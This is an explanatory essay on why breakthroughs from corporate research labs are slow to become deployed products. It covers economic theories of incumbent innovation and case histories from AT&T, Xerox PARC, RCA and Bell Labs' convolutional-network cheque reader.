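# How research breakthroughs made inside large firms become deployed AI capabilities

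## The steps from research result to deployed model, and why firms stop partway

Much of the technology inside today's AI systems came out of the research laboratories of large companies such as AT&T, Microsoft and Google. Some of it reached users quickly, but some took years, and in several cases a different company brought it to market. The best-known case is the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. Most people first encountered it in November 2022, when OpenAI, a much smaller company, released the chatbot ChatGPT. Google then had money, computers, data and more than a billion users, but it had not yet opened a general chatbot to the wider public.

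A firm can use a technique without making it public, so a technique that hasn't been released may still be in use. Deployment means putting a system into regular use, either as a public product or as a hidden component of one. Release is a narrower term that means giving people outside the firm access to a model, through a product, a paid interface or a published copy. Internal use, by the firm's own staff or systems, can come before release or replace it. The adoption lag of a technique is the time between its first publication or working prototype and its regular use in leading deployed systems.

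### What a model is and what it costs

A neural network is a large mathematical function that turns input numbers into output numbers through layers of simple arithmetic. The output depends on the network's parameters, which are the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic. To train the network, a program repeatedly runs examples through it, measures how wrong the output is, and slightly adjusts each parameter to reduce the error.

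A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). To produce a longer answer, a program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the answer is complete. The transformer is one way of arranging the network's layers.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is about six operations per parameter per token of training text. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10^23 operations. Running a finished model takes around two operations per parameter per token, so GPT-3 needed about 350 billion operations for each token of an answer. After paying once for a training run, the firm keeps paying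 to generate answers for as long as the model has users.

### From prototype to release

A result usually begins as a prototype, with a few researchers showing that a method works, often on a small model and a standard test. Many results stop there because the researchers get their credit from the publication and move on, or because the prototype does worse than the system the company already sells. A manager who compares the two on current measures sees no reason to fund more work.

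Scaling up means training the same design with more parameters, more text and more chips. The firm must pay for this before it knows the outcome, and other teams want the same chips. A method can also be too early to be commercially useful. The business economist David Teece (2018), in *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy*, notes that AI gained currency in the 1950s but needed cheaper and faster computing to become commercially interesting.

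The scaled-up model then needs further training so that people unfamiliar with it can use it. A raw language model continues text, and may answer a question with five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. One method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains the model towards answers that people prefer. A firm that skips this step will see its raw model as unreliable and of little practical use.

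Testers look for false statements, abusive or dangerous output, leaks of private data and legal risks. Language models never pass these tests cleanly, so someone has to decide how many errors are tolerable. A firm known for reliable answers has more to lose from each error than an unknown one. A model can remain at this stage for a long time without anyone deciding against its release.

The firm must then be able to afford to run the model for users. A search engine funded by advertising earns a small amount per query, so if a model's answer costs more than that, each additional query adds to the loss. Engineers can lower the cost by shrinking the model, training a smaller one to copy it, or designing chips for the job, but all of these take time. Even if the firm can afford to run the model, the product can fail because its answers are too slow.

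A working, affordable model still needs a product and a team responsible for it, with a budget, a launch date and a superior who holds the team to both. If the model improves an existing product, that product's team can build it in, and users may never notice. If it needs its own product, someone has to set up a new team, perhaps against the wishes of the people whose product it would replace.

The last step is release. Executives decide whether to launch the model widely, run a limited trial or keep it for internal use. They may hold back for fear that competitors will copy the model, as well as for fear that it will cause harm. Kenneth Arrow observed in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that any productive use of information reveals at least part of it, and that employees who change firms take it with them.

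Projects loop back through these steps and sometimes skip one. Where a project stopped still matters, because it helps separate engineering problems, such as a model that cost too much per answer, from organizational ones, such as a cheap, tested model that no one at the firm was responsible for.

### What an incumbent stands to gain

An incumbent is a firm that already earns substantial profit in the market a new technology would affect. Arrow's paper contains the classic reason why such a firm might not bother to innovate. Suppose it earns 100 a year from its present product and would earn 120 with a new one. The new product would add only 20 to its profit. A newcomer has no existing profit to replace, so it would gain the full 120 if the new product made the old one obsolete. Economists call the incumbent's weaker incentive the replacement effect.

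Arrow developed the argument for inventions that lower production costs, and assumed that only the monopolist could invent in the monopolist's market. He also showed that the incumbent's disadvantage can never exceed its old profit, and that it shrinks in relative terms as the invention gets bigger. If the old product earns 100 and the new one would earn 1,000, the incumbent gains 900 and the newcomer 1,000. The replacement effect therefore gives a firm little reason to neglect an invention whose importance it understands, but it can discourage a firm that expects only a modest improvement.

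The assumption that the monopolist is safe from entry drew the main reply. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of the field, sets out the model that Richard Gilbert and David Newbery published in 1982, in which an incumbent and a newcomer compete for a patent and the bigger spender wins for certain. Invented figures show how it works, for a new product that is better than the old one but does not kill it:

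| Who brings out the new product | Incumbent's yearly profit | Newcomer's yearly profit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 0 |
| The incumbent | 120 | 0 |
| The newcomer | 40 | 50 |

If the newcomer wins the patent, the two firms compete, prices fall, and together they earn less than a monopolist would. The newcomer will therefore pay up to 50 for the patent. The incumbent will pay up to 80, because it earns 120 if it wins the patent and 40 if it loses. Arrow's monopolist compared its profit from the new product with its existing profit, whereas this incumbent compares it with what it would earn if the newcomer won.

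Gilbert lists several strong assumptions that the result needs, including that the patent shuts out everyone else and that there is no other way into the market. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, added that the result holds only if the winner cannot resell the patent; otherwise the more efficient developer wins the race. The central assumption, that a patent shuts out everyone else, fits AI poorly, since no patent has kept rivals from building transformers.

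In 1983 Jennifer Reinganum dropped the assumption that research spending guarantees a discovery. In her model, spending only raises the chance of one in any given period. A simplified example follows the same logic. Suppose an incumbent's old product is worth 100, a new product that would wipe it out is worth 120, and the incumbent sees a three in ten chance that a rival will develop the new product if it doesn't do so itself. In seven cases out of ten, the incumbent's success adds only 20 to what it would otherwise have. In the other three, it would otherwise have nothing, so success adds 120. The average gain is 50, while a newcomer gains 120 in either case. The incumbent therefore invests less than its challenger and, as Reinganum (1984) concluded in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, is less likely than not to patent the innovation.

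Theory does not settle whether an incumbent or a newcomer will invest more. Gilbert points out that if the old technology remains a close substitute for the new one, the incumbent can, under plausible assumptions, invest more than twice as much as the newcomer. When the innovation is a new product, an incumbent can also sell the old and new products to different customers and earn more than a newcomer that has only the new one. Gilbert's survey also covers simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski in which a firm with a large stock of past research relies on it and spends less, while a rival that is behind spends more to catch up. That possibility seems relevant to a company with the strongest laboratory in its field.

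The best measurement in this literature comes from the hard disk drive industry. Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, fitted a model of competing firms to data on drive makers from 1981 to 1998. Incumbents innovated less than new entrants, despite strong motives to pre-empt them and a substantial cost advantage. Incumbents' reluctance to eat into their own sales, known as the replacement effect, explains at least 57 percent of the gap. This is one model of one industry, but it suggests that the replacement effect can outweigh the fear of entry in practice.

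The replacement effect predicts that incumbents in AI will mostly delay products that threaten their main income, and that these delays will shorten abruptly once a rival looks close. It predicts little delay when a technique only makes the existing product better or cheaper. If Gilbert and Newbery are right, incumbents should deploy before the rival does.

### What a firm can see and what it can use

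*Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) examines how firms organise knowledge, rather than treating the firm as a single decision-maker as the explanations above do. It focuses on innovations that keep a product's components but change how they fit together. Its running example is a maker of large ceiling fans, whose motor and blade groups meet regularly and have learned which facts about each other's work they can ignore. These habits are efficient as long as the design stays the same. When someone introduces a portable fan, the motor and blades are much the same but interact differently. The two groups may then keep discussing the wrong things without noticing until the design fails.

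Henderson and Clark tested the idea on the machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon. That industry went through four waves of such innovation, and each time a new entrant took the lead. They also use the theory to explain why Xerox was late with small copiers and RCA with transistor radios. Unlike a firm held back by the replacement effect, the incumbent here may invest heavily in the new technology and believe that it understands it, but still release a late or ill-fitting product because it treated the technology as an extension of the old product. A search company, for example, might see a language model as a better component for search and not recognize that conversation could be a product itself.

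Existing customers can also keep a firm from seeing a technology's value. Christensen and Bower (1996), in *Customer power, strategic investment, and the failure of leading firms*, again studied disk drives and found that established firms led in all kinds of technologies, including radical ones, when their existing customers wanted them. The same firms failed with simpler technologies that at first suited only new markets, because firms direct money and effort to projects that powerful customers support. Those technologies then improved until they could compete in the main market. Christensen (1997), in *The Innovator's Dilemma*, generalized this into an account of how great firms fail. Applied to AI, the account predicts that incumbents will move quickly, even when the science is difficult, if present users or advertisers ask for the result, and slowly on anything that looks like a toy.

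The evidence for Christensen's theory is weaker than its fame suggests. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* reports experts' assessments of 77 cases that Christensen and his co-author Michael Raynor had used as examples. Only seven showed all four elements of the theory: incumbents that were steadily improving their products, had overshot what customers needed, could have responded, and floundered. In 30 cases the experts disputed that the incumbent could have responded, and in 29 the incumbent did not flounder. The experts may have misjudged some cases, but not enough for the theory to hold as a law. The narrower finding about where resources go inside a firm does not depend on those 77 cases.

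In a framework he first published in 1986, Teece argues that who profits from a working invention depends on how easily others can imitate it and on who holds the complementary assets. These are whatever else a firm needs to profit from the invention, such as customers, distribution and manufacturing, and in AI also data and chips. Where imitation is easy, profit tends to go to the owner of the scarce complementary assets, even if that firm enters the market late. In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, Teece describes EMI, the British company that developed the CAT scanner. EMI brought it to the United States in 1973, lost the lead within six years and had left the business by the eighth year.

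On this view, Google should have been well placed regardless of who launched first. The framework is less useful for explaining why Google did not launch, and Teece concedes that his 1986 article "ducked" the question of why inventions so often fail to reach the market. He offers a more useful point in his later paper. Enabling technologies, which make many other products possible, bring their inventors only a tiny fraction of the value they create, so private firms tend to underinvest in them. The transformer is an enabling technology, so the gains from publishing it should spread widely, and the inventor should keep the most where it can use the technique in products it already owns.

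A firm must be able to understand someone else's discovery before it can use it. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) define the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it commercially, and argue that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. This explains how a small company staffed with researchers could build on a published Google paper. The same applies within a firm, where a few go-betweens are not enough to transfer knowledge between units if the receiving group lacks the background to understand them. A product team without machine-learning engineers may get little from even an excellent laboratory in the same firm. Transfers should therefore be fastest where researchers and product engineers have similar training or move between the two groups.

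### The theories applied to Google and OpenAI

Recent AI history broadly fits this literature. Google, Meta and Microsoft had long been central to AI research, but mostly younger firms led in turning large models into products meant to do far more than existing software. OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere did this with language, and Stability AI with images. This is an analogy, and several of the theories fit it equally well. From outside, a firm protecting its search income would look much the same as one that could not picture a chatbot as a product.

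Google's case fits Christensen's account less well in one respect. He advised incumbents to set up an independent organisation for the disruptive technology, away from the budgets and customers of the main business. Google's AI laboratories were close to this, since they worked with a large degree of independence, but that did not secure the company the lead in language models as products.

A likely reason is that the laboratories could choose their research questions but relied on the parent company for launches, users and revenue. That left them free only until they had a prototype, or perhaps a large trained model, after which the parent judged the project by its own measures. The founders of a new company can accept two poor years for a chance at a fortune in ten. A manager inside a large firm who does the same will have two years of bad performance figures, and may lose the project to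 someone who will steer it towards a quicker and safer result.

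## Inventions shelved or lost by corporate laboratories, 1930s to 1990s

Large companies left their laboratories' inventions unused long before language models existed. Writers on innovation often cite three American cases: AT&T's answering machine, Xerox's personal computer and RCA's transistor radio. The science worked in all three, but the usual accounts make the companies look more foolish than they were.

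### AT&T and the answering machine

AT&T, which held a monopoly on the American telephone system, founded Bell Telephone Laboratories (Bell Labs) in 1925 to improve that system. The Danish inventor Valdemar Poulsen had already demonstrated magnetic recording in Paris in 1900 with his "telegraphone", which stored speech as a pattern of magnetism along a steel wire and could answer a telephone. An American company tried to market it and failed.

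Bell Labs began its own major effort in magnetic recording in 1930 under the engineer Clarence Hickman (Rhodes 1999, *Clarence Hickman and Magnetic Recording*). Hickman described the main advance in a 1978 letter, published in *Clarence Hickman #2* (Brady 1999). The telegraphone's wire had to run at about six feet per second. Hickman switched to thin tape, an eighth of an inch wide, and moved the magnetic poles that recorded the signal so that they faced each other. The tape sounded much better and had to run at only about nine inches per second.

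For six months in 1934, callers to Bell Labs reached an answering machine that played a recorded greeting and let them leave a message, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How the Spread of the Answering Machine Got Put on Hold*. Communications of the ACM's *Bell Labs and Centralized Innovation* reports that AT&T ordered the laboratory to stop its research on magnetic tape soon afterwards.

The reasons became known in the 1990s, when the historian Mark Clark found Hickman's notebook and the managers' memoranda in the company's archives. AT&T's management believed that people would telephone less if they knew that someone might be recording them. One executive had written in 1930, before Hickman's machine existed, that such a device "would greatly restrict the use of the telephone". Business people might fear that a recording could undo a written contract, and callers with something to hide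 might stop calling. Accounts disagree about how many calls were at stake, and neither of the figures below looks like a measurement. Communications of the ACM gives an AT&T estimate, quoted by Clark, that about two-thirds of calls were obscene, indecent or ethically dubious. Smithsonian magazine puts the possible loss at up to a third of AT&T's business, and traces that figure to the company that had failed to sell the telegraphone.

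AT&T had no competitors, since it forbade customers to connect other companies' equipment to its lines. Customers who wanted messages taken also had another option. From 1936, according to the website Recording History, AT&T let small businesses forward their calls to a distant switchboard, where an operator at an answering service wrote the message down. This was expensive, but it was reliable and left no recording.

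This is nearly a pure case of Arrow's replacement effect, except that economists model a firm that knows what it stands to lose, whereas AT&T was guessing. People kept using the telephone after recording became common.

A popular account, Gizmodo's *How Ma Bell Shelved the Future for 60 Years*, overstates the delay. Hickman's notebook lay unnoticed for roughly sixty years, but magnetic recording was never lost. Even Bell Labs published *Sound Recording on Magnetic Tape* (1937) and later found a small market for its recorders. The German electrical company AEG showed a commercial tape recorder, the Magnetophon, in Berlin in 1935, according to the Computer History Museum's *1935*. AEG had started from a different invention, Fritz Pfleumer's paper strip coated with iron powder. German machines brought tape recording to the United States after the Second World War.

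The delay was longer for the answering machine. AT&T offered one to customers 17 years after the 1934 trial, but most American homes did not have one until the 1980s. The 1930s order can hardly explain the delay after AT&T's offering, though the company's ban on other makers' machines, which lasted for some years, may explain part of it.

Hickman's machine seems to be a counterexample to the conclusion in Communications of the ACM that Bell Labs could never originate a technology that might threaten the telephone system. The laboratory invented the machine, built it and ran it for half a year, and management intervened only when the next step would have been to sell it.

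### Xerox's computer and Xerox's printer

Xerox, which made its money from office copiers, opened the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in 1970. By 1973 PARC had built the Alto, a single-user computer with a mouse and a screen that could show a full page. Researchers soon added overlapping windows and Ethernet, a way to connect machines in a building. Xerox built around 2,000 Altos, and many of its staff used them every day.

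PARC's research continued, but in the later 1970s Xerox's managers turned down a proposal for a commercial version of its Alto computer and chose a simpler word processor from the company's Dallas division. In 1981 Xerox began selling a successor to the Alto, the Star, at more than $16,000 per workstation. Apple's engineers had seen PARC's work in 1979, on a visit that Xerox allowed in exchange for a chance to buy Apple shares. Apple released its first computer along these lines, the Lisa, in 1983 at about $10,000, and it sold poorly. The Macintosh followed in 1984 at $2,495.

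Xerox reached the market two years before Apple, contrary to the common story that it never tried. Falling chip prices explain much of the eleven-year gap between the first Alto and the Macintosh, since the Alto was too expensive to sell to households in 1973. Xerox might have had a cheaper machine ready by the early 1980s, but it did not.

Departing employees brought much of the rest to other companies. Robert Metcalfe, one of Ethernet's inventors, founded the networking company 3Com, and Charles Simonyi took his experience with PARC's word processor to Microsoft.

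PARC's other famous invention, the laser printer, went much better for Xerox. Engineer Gary Starkweather used a laser to draw a page on the light-sensitive drum of a copier, which then printed the page as it would a copy. He had this working at PARC by the end of 1971, but Xerox didn't bring out its 9700 laser printer until 1977, after IBM already had one on the market. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020), in *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research*, note that inventions close to the copier business, such as this one, earned back what Xerox had spent on PARC, at least for a time.

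The printer and the personal computer came from the same laboratory in the same years, under the same parent company, which is about as close to a controlled comparison as this history offers. Most of the printer was a copier, so Xerox already had the factories, repair staff and customers for it, which Teece calls complementary assets. Xerox had few of these for a personal computer, which also needed cheap chips, outside programmers and dealers.

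### RCA and the transistor radio

The standard account of RCA comes from Henderson and Clark. In the mid-1950s, engineers at RCA's research centre built a prototype portable transistor radio, but the company saw little reason to pursue what looked like an inferior technology. Sony, then a small company, used such radios to enter the American market. RCA struggled to match them, even though Sony built them for years with technology licensed from RCA.

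The transistor came from Bell Labs, so RCA's licence, whatever it covered, was not for the basic device. Bell licensed the transistor to other companies, including Texas Instruments, as Radio World's *The Transistor Portable Radio* explains. Sony also paid for transistor patents, according to the Portuguese museum Museu Faraday.

The American company Regency, not Sony, sold the first transistor radio, in 1954, for $49.95. *Regency's Development of the TR-1 Transistor Radio* describes profit margins so thin that the firm struggled to keep going. Sony released its first model, the TR-55, in August or September 1955 and its shirt-pocket TR-63 in 1957. RCA also entered the market, and The Henry Ford, a museum in Michigan, has an RCA Victor transistor radio from the 1950s.

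RCA was therefore a few years late at most, and buyers hardly had to wait because other firms were already selling transistor radios. RCA lost the lead in a fast-growing market. But in 1954 Regency was barely breaking even on its $50 radio, so a maker of larger, better-sounding sets could reasonably have expected little from the product.

### How much of their research firms use themselves

These cases became famous because another company succeeded with the same idea. An invention that one firm shelves and nobody else builds usually gets little attention, and few people retell the cases where an invention went smoothly into a product. To see what is typical, economists have matched companies' scientific papers with their patents. Patents list earlier work, often including scientific papers, so a company's patent that cites the company's own paper is a sign that the research was useful inside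 the firm.

Shvadron (2025) applied this to listed American companies in *Bread Upon the Waters*. The table covers 224,881 papers from 1980 to 2000, old enough for later patents to have appeared. In an indirect link, outside researchers cited the company's paper, and the company's patent then cited their work or work that built on it.

| Link between the paper and the firm's own patents | Share of papers | Average years until the patent |
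|---|---|---|
| Patent cites the paper | 7.0% | 3.5 |
| Through one outside paper | 7.3% | 8.2 |
| Through two | 12.3% | 11.2 |
| Through three | 13.6% | 13.4 |
| No link found | 59.8% | – |

Direct links cover 7 percent of the papers and indirect ones another 33 percent. In Shvadron's main example, two IBM researchers discovered a material in 1986 that superconducts at unusually high temperatures. Sixteen IBM patents cite their paper, and another 563 cite outside research that followed from it. By a standard method of valuing patents, the sixteen were worth $146 million to IBM and the others $1.9 billion.

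The indirect figure is somewhat doubtful because the median paper in the study's main sample has about 2,100 outside descendants within three steps, and a company with thousands of patents may well cite one of them by coincidence. Shvadron acknowledges that a larger pool of follow-on papers automatically gives a firm more to cite. The 7 percent with a single step are the most convincing of the indirect links, and the three-step links, the largest group, are the least convincing.

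Patent citations are also a rough measure of use. Lawyers add some of them, and others are only background. A firm can use a finding in a product without patenting anything, or hold a patent and never make the product. Xerox, for example, could have patented every part of the Alto, citing its own papers each time, without selling any machines. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer checked the measure against a 1994 survey of laboratory directors that covered 772 of the firms they studied. Companies whose patents cited other firms' papers also tended to report that other firms' research had helped their projects. This supports using citations as a sign of influence on invention, but the check did not cover deployment.

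With those limits, most corporate papers appear to lead to nothing the firm patents. This is mostly ordinary attrition, since most research of any kind leads to no product. PARC is famous for a narrower failure, in which others used its work while its owner largely did not. The figures in Arora, Belenzon and Sheer give mixed evidence on how common that is. Papers cited in a firm's own patents received an average of 1.1 citations from other companies' patents, compared with 0.1 for the remaining papers, so outsiders tend to use the same research as the firm. But the remaining papers are so numerous that, on a rough calculation, they still receive about half of all outside citations. Of the 2,781 firms that published, 734 cited their own papers in a patent, while 984 had papers that other firms cited.

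### When outsiders build on a firm's research

Whether this outside use hurts the firm depends on who uses the research. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer studied 3,807 American manufacturers from 1980 to 2015 and about 800,000 of their papers. A firm's stock-market value was higher when its own patents used its research and lower when close competitors' patents did. Firms also published more after using their own research and less after rivals used it.

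A promising field attracts the firm and its rivals at the same time, which complicates the analysis. The researchers therefore used differences in research tax credits, which lead some rivals to invent more for reasons unrelated to the science. They estimate that a firm needs about 0.6 citations from its own patents to offset the harm from one citation by a rival. They do not claim to have shown cause and effect, but the pattern held under several other specifications.

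In 1990 corporate patents cited their own firm's research about as often as rivals' research, according to the American Economic Association's *The risk of research* (2021), a summary of the published version. By 2015 they cited rivals' research twice as often.

Shvadron finds the opposite effect for follow-on research that comes mostly from universities. Good papers can attract both more outside research and more money from the firm, so a link between the two doesn't show that one causes the other. Shvadron therefore used an instrumental variable, a source of chance variation in the attention papers received that had nothing to do with their quality. Publishers' staff generally grouped papers into issues in the order the journal had accepted them. If an issue happened to include a paper by a famous scientist, more people picked it up in the library, and its other papers gained readers by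 luck.

Shvadron measured fame by the H-index, the largest number h for which an author has h papers with at least h citations each. The instrument is the sum of the two highest H-indexes among the other authors in the issue. Comparing papers from the same journal and year, Shvadron first estimated how much follow-on research came from having famous neighbours, then tested whether the firms behind those papers acted differently afterwards.

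This test used 164,516 observations from 1,522 firms, covering papers published between 1990 and 2012. Doubling the follow-on research raised the company authors' chance of publishing again from about 50 to 59 percent, and their chance of patenting five or more years later from about 30 to 37 percent. It also made them more likely to be publishing for the firm ten years later, which runs against the common fear that publishing mainly helps employees leave. The effect on patents from three years onwards was positive but too uncertain to rely on.

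These effects look large, and their direction seems more certain than their size. Without the instrument, the estimated gain in later publication is about half a percentage point per doubling, roughly a fifteenth of the instrumented estimate. Shvadron suggests that estimates without the instrument may understate the benefit because academics sometimes avoid building on corporate work. Or the firm's own managers may have noticed the paper because of its famous neighbour, which would help its authors even if no one outside followed up. The instrument was also stronger before journals moved online in the early 2000s, and the main analysis leaves out conference proceedings, where machine-learning researchers publish much of their work.

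### The retreat from corporate science

Large firms have been doing less of this research. In *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2018) followed more than 4,000 listed American companies and their 452,297 papers from 1980 to 2006. Within a given publishing firm, the number of papers fell by about 20 percent per decade. Among firms that were already publishing in the early 1980s, it fell by about 25 percent, from roughly 19 papers a year to 14 a decade later. Papers in the most influential quarter of journals fell by about a third, while those in the least influential quarter hardly changed. IBM published 1,212 papers in 1992 and 602 in 2006, while its annual patents rose from 853 to 3,626.

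Companies might have become more secretive, or research might have become more expensive. The study tested the second explanation by looking at the value of firms' existing research. If new research cost more, that value should have risen, just as old houses gain value when building costs rise. Instead, investors and acquiring companies put less value on a record of publication than before, while the value of patents did not fall. Patents drew on science at least as much as before, and that science was no older. Research apparently remained useful to invention but became less profitable for the firm that paid for it.

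Secrecy is harder to rule out as a cause of the decline in IBM's papers. In 1989 IBM began requiring its scientists to earn part of their credit through patents, which may explain some of the decline. But this incentive should mainly have discouraged minor applied papers, and the best papers declined most steeply. Spending data also suggest that companies shifted away from research. Research, as opposed to development, fell from about 30 percent of American business R&D in 1985 to below 20 percent in 2015 (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, *The Changing Structure of American Innovation*, 2019).

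They also describe a dilemma for managers. A company has to shield research from its business divisions' short-term targets because research takes too long to meet them, but managers who remember PARC fear paying for a laboratory that has lost touch with the business. Many firms bought ideas from universities and start-ups instead, and several of the great laboratories shrank or closed. Xerox spun PARC off as a separate company in 2002, and DuPont closed its central laboratory in 2016.

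The large laboratories may have been better at turning science into products than their famous failures suggest. In *The reorganization of the American innovation ecosystem*, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2025) find that patents now cite novel science less, and that this drop is correlated with large firms' withdrawal from research, though the correlation cannot show that the withdrawal caused the drop. Start-ups with venture capital seem to have filled part of the gap, since the use of science in patents rose in the fields they entered, mostly the life sciences and information technology. Both start-ups and large firms neglected chemicals and materials.

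## Convolutional networks at AT&T, 1988 to 2007

Researchers at Bell Labs developed the convolutional network, a type of neural network suited to images and one of the founding techniques of modern AI. Unlike magnetic recording, which Bell Labs managers had stopped work on in the 1930s, the technique was put to use, and within eight years American banks were reading cheques with it. AT&T broke itself up at almost the same time, and the people behind the cheque reader ended up in three different companies.

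### How the network reads a digit

A computer stores a scanned image as a grid of numbers, each giving the brightness of one dot (pixel). An ordinary neural network may connect every pixel to every unit in its first layer. This takes tens of thousands of parameters even for a small image, and the network must learn to recognize a stroke separately in each place it might appear.

A convolutional network processes an image through a small window. LeNet-5, described in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998), uses a window of 5 by 5 pixels. The network multiplies the 25 brightness values by 25 learned weights, then adds up the results and a constant. The total is high where the patch resembles the pattern in the weights, such as a slanted edge. The window then moves by one pixel, and the network repeats the calculation with the same weights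 and constant. This set of weights is called a filter, and the grid of totals it produces, called a feature map, shows where the pattern appears in the image. LeNet-5's first layer has six filters, and because each is reused across the image, the layer has 122,304 connections but only 156 parameters.

The network then pools each feature map by averaging every 2-by-2 block, which shrinks a 28-by-28 map to 14 by 14 and blurs the exact positions of features. This helps because those positions vary from one writer to the next. A seven has the end of a horizontal stroke at the upper left, a corner at the upper right and the end of a vertical stroke lower down, but their exact positions hardly matter. A second round of filters and pooling detects combinations of features like these, and the last layers classify the character. Training sets the filters, so nobody has to design them by hand.

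The Japanese computer scientist Kunihiko Fukushima had built a similar layered network by 1980, but he had no method for training all its layers together on labelled examples. The French computer scientist Yann LeCun used backpropagation to do this, which calculates how much each parameter contributed to an error. He first tried it in Toronto on characters he had drawn with a mouse, then joined Bell Labs in October 1988.

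### From postcodes to cheques

Bell Labs gave LeCun a powerful workstation of his own and a collection of handwritten digits from US ZIP codes. He recalls in *Yann LeCun Interview* that within three months his network beat the other methods people had tried on those digits. The first version skipped positions as it moved its window across the image, because the group lacked the computing power to process every position.

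*Bell Labs and the ‘neural’ network, 1986–1996*, by the historian Harry Law, reports that the group's 1988 system misread 6 percent of digits, LeCun's later network misread 5 percent, and an updated version of his network misread 3.4 percent in 1990. The group put the human error rate at 2.5 percent.

These tests covered only single digits that people had prepared beforehand. Postal workers collected the envelopes, and contractors for the US Postal Service worked out how to separate each ZIP code into digits. The 1990 version used 9,298 digits from mail that passed through Buffalo, New York. Law argues that the researchers' talk of brains and perception hid this labour. He has a good case on the separation of digits, since the group wrote of "minimal preprocessing" and later conceded that this step was very difficult. Single-digit scores also overstate how well a system reads whole codes.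 With an error rate of 3.4 percent per digit, about 16 percent of five-digit codes would contain at least one mistake if errors were independent.

The Postal Service's system therefore tried to read only some envelopes. In 1993 Craig Nohl, a Bell Labs researcher, said it could read about three-quarters of handwritten ZIP codes and sent the rest to human sorters.

AT&T had commercial reasons to pursue this work. It had given up its local telephone companies in 1984 and gained the right to sell computers, and one former Bell Labs executive recalled that the change pushed the laboratory towards products. In 1991 AT&T bought NCR, which made machines that photographed and sorted cheques for banks. Clerks read the amounts from the pictures and typed them in, which was slow and expensive.

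### How the cheque reader worked

A cheque is harder to read than a row of separate digits. The program first has to find the amount, which it can confuse with the date or the cheque number, and then decide where one character ends and the next begins. A wrong cut can produce a convincing character, since the right half of a 4 may look like a 1. LeCun and his colleagues therefore had each stage pass several possibilities to the next, with higher penalties for less likely ones.

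The first stage marked rectangles that might contain the amount. The second cut the writing in each rectangle into pieces of ink and listed every way of grouping neighbouring pieces into characters. For each group, LeNet-5 assigned a penalty to each of 95 printable characters and to a "rubbish" class for groups that were not characters. A grammar encoding every valid way to write a sum of money then removed invalid strings, such as those with two decimal points. The program added up the penalties for each remaining sequence of characters and chose the sequence with the lowest total.

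The same penalties gave a measure of confidence:

probability of the best reading = e^(−its penalty) ÷ the sum of e^(−penalty) over all valid readings

Suppose the program's best reading of a cheque is $45.00, with a penalty of 1, and the only other reading is $95.00. If the penalty for $95.00 is 6, the program's confidence in $45.00 is 99 percent. If that penalty is 1.2, confidence falls to 55 percent, and the cheque should go to a clerk.

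This ability to reject cheques made the product worth buying, because a system that had to read every cheque would have made far more mistakes. The bank's threshold was for the machine to read half the cheques with an error rate below 1 percent, leaving the rest to people. Le Cun, Bottou and Bengio report in *Reading Checks with Multilayer Graph Transformer Networks* that on a natural mixture of business and personal cheques the system read 50 percent correctly, rejected 49 percent and got 1 percent wrong, or about one error in every 51 cheques it did not reject.

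Machine-printed business cheques were easier to read. On 646 of them, the new system read 82 percent correctly, misread 1 percent and rejected 17 percent, while its predecessor had read 68 percent correctly at the same error rate. LeCun and colleagues attribute the improvement to a bigger network trained on more data, better use of the grammar and a design that was easy to adjust. Initial training used 500,000 character images. The paper's main theoretical idea, training all the stages together on whole cheques, contributed little here because the group applied it to only a small share of the parameters.

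Outside firms tested the reader against commercial rivals in 1995 and found it better. According to the 1998 paper, NCR's machines had been using it in several American banks since June 1996. The paper gives the volume as millions of cheques per day in the abstract and results, but millions per month in the introduction. The monthly figure is safer because the earlier conference paper also gives it.

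The adoption lag was about seven years, counted from LeCun's 1989 paper on the network, and much of the work in that time went into the rest of the cheque-reading system. Nothing suggests that AT&T held the technique back. A machine that read cheques threatened no AT&T income, and NCR already had the equipment and counted banks among its customers, so the replacement effect predicts little delay in this case.

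### The 1996 split as LeCun recalls it

LeCun has described what happened next several times, including in a Twitter thread that a critical blogger copied into flyingpenguin's *ConvNets Patent by AT&T Bell Labs*. In his account, the team was at a restaurant celebrating the reader's deployment in a bank when AT&T announced that it would split into three companies. The researchers stayed with AT&T, the engineers who had made the system practical went to Lucent, the new telephone equipment company, and the product group went to NCR. AT&T's lawyers gave the convolutional network patents to NCR, where nobody knew what a convolutional network was. LeCun felt "essentially forbidden" to work on his own invention. He stopped this research until he left AT&T in 2002, then resumed it, hoping NCR would not notice, and opened champagne when the patents expired in 2007.

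This is one participant's recollection from more than twenty years later, and other evidence supports only parts of it. The 1998 paper lists its AT&T authors at AT&T Labs and thanks contributors "now at AT&T and Lucent Technologies", which is consistent with the staff having been divided. Law's history stops in 1996, but he finds that the group's applications were mostly inside AT&T, with companies it owned or with the Postal Service. Losing NCR would therefore have taken away one of the researchers' few routes to customers.

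The dates are less consistent. LeCun wrote in his thread that banks were using the reader in 1995, a year after a French bank put it in cash machines, but the 1998 paper dates its use in American banks to June 1996. The dinner may have marked an earlier installation or trial.

Patent records show a transfer from AT&T to NCR for only one of two character-recognition patents by Denker, Howard, LeCun and a fourth inventor. *Hierarchical constrained automatic learning neural network for character recognition*, which covers the version with separate pooling, was transferred effective 29 March 1996. *Hierarchical constrained automatic learning network for character recognition*, which covers the version that skips positions, has no recorded transfer to NCR and lapsed in October 2003 because nobody paid the fee to keep it in force.

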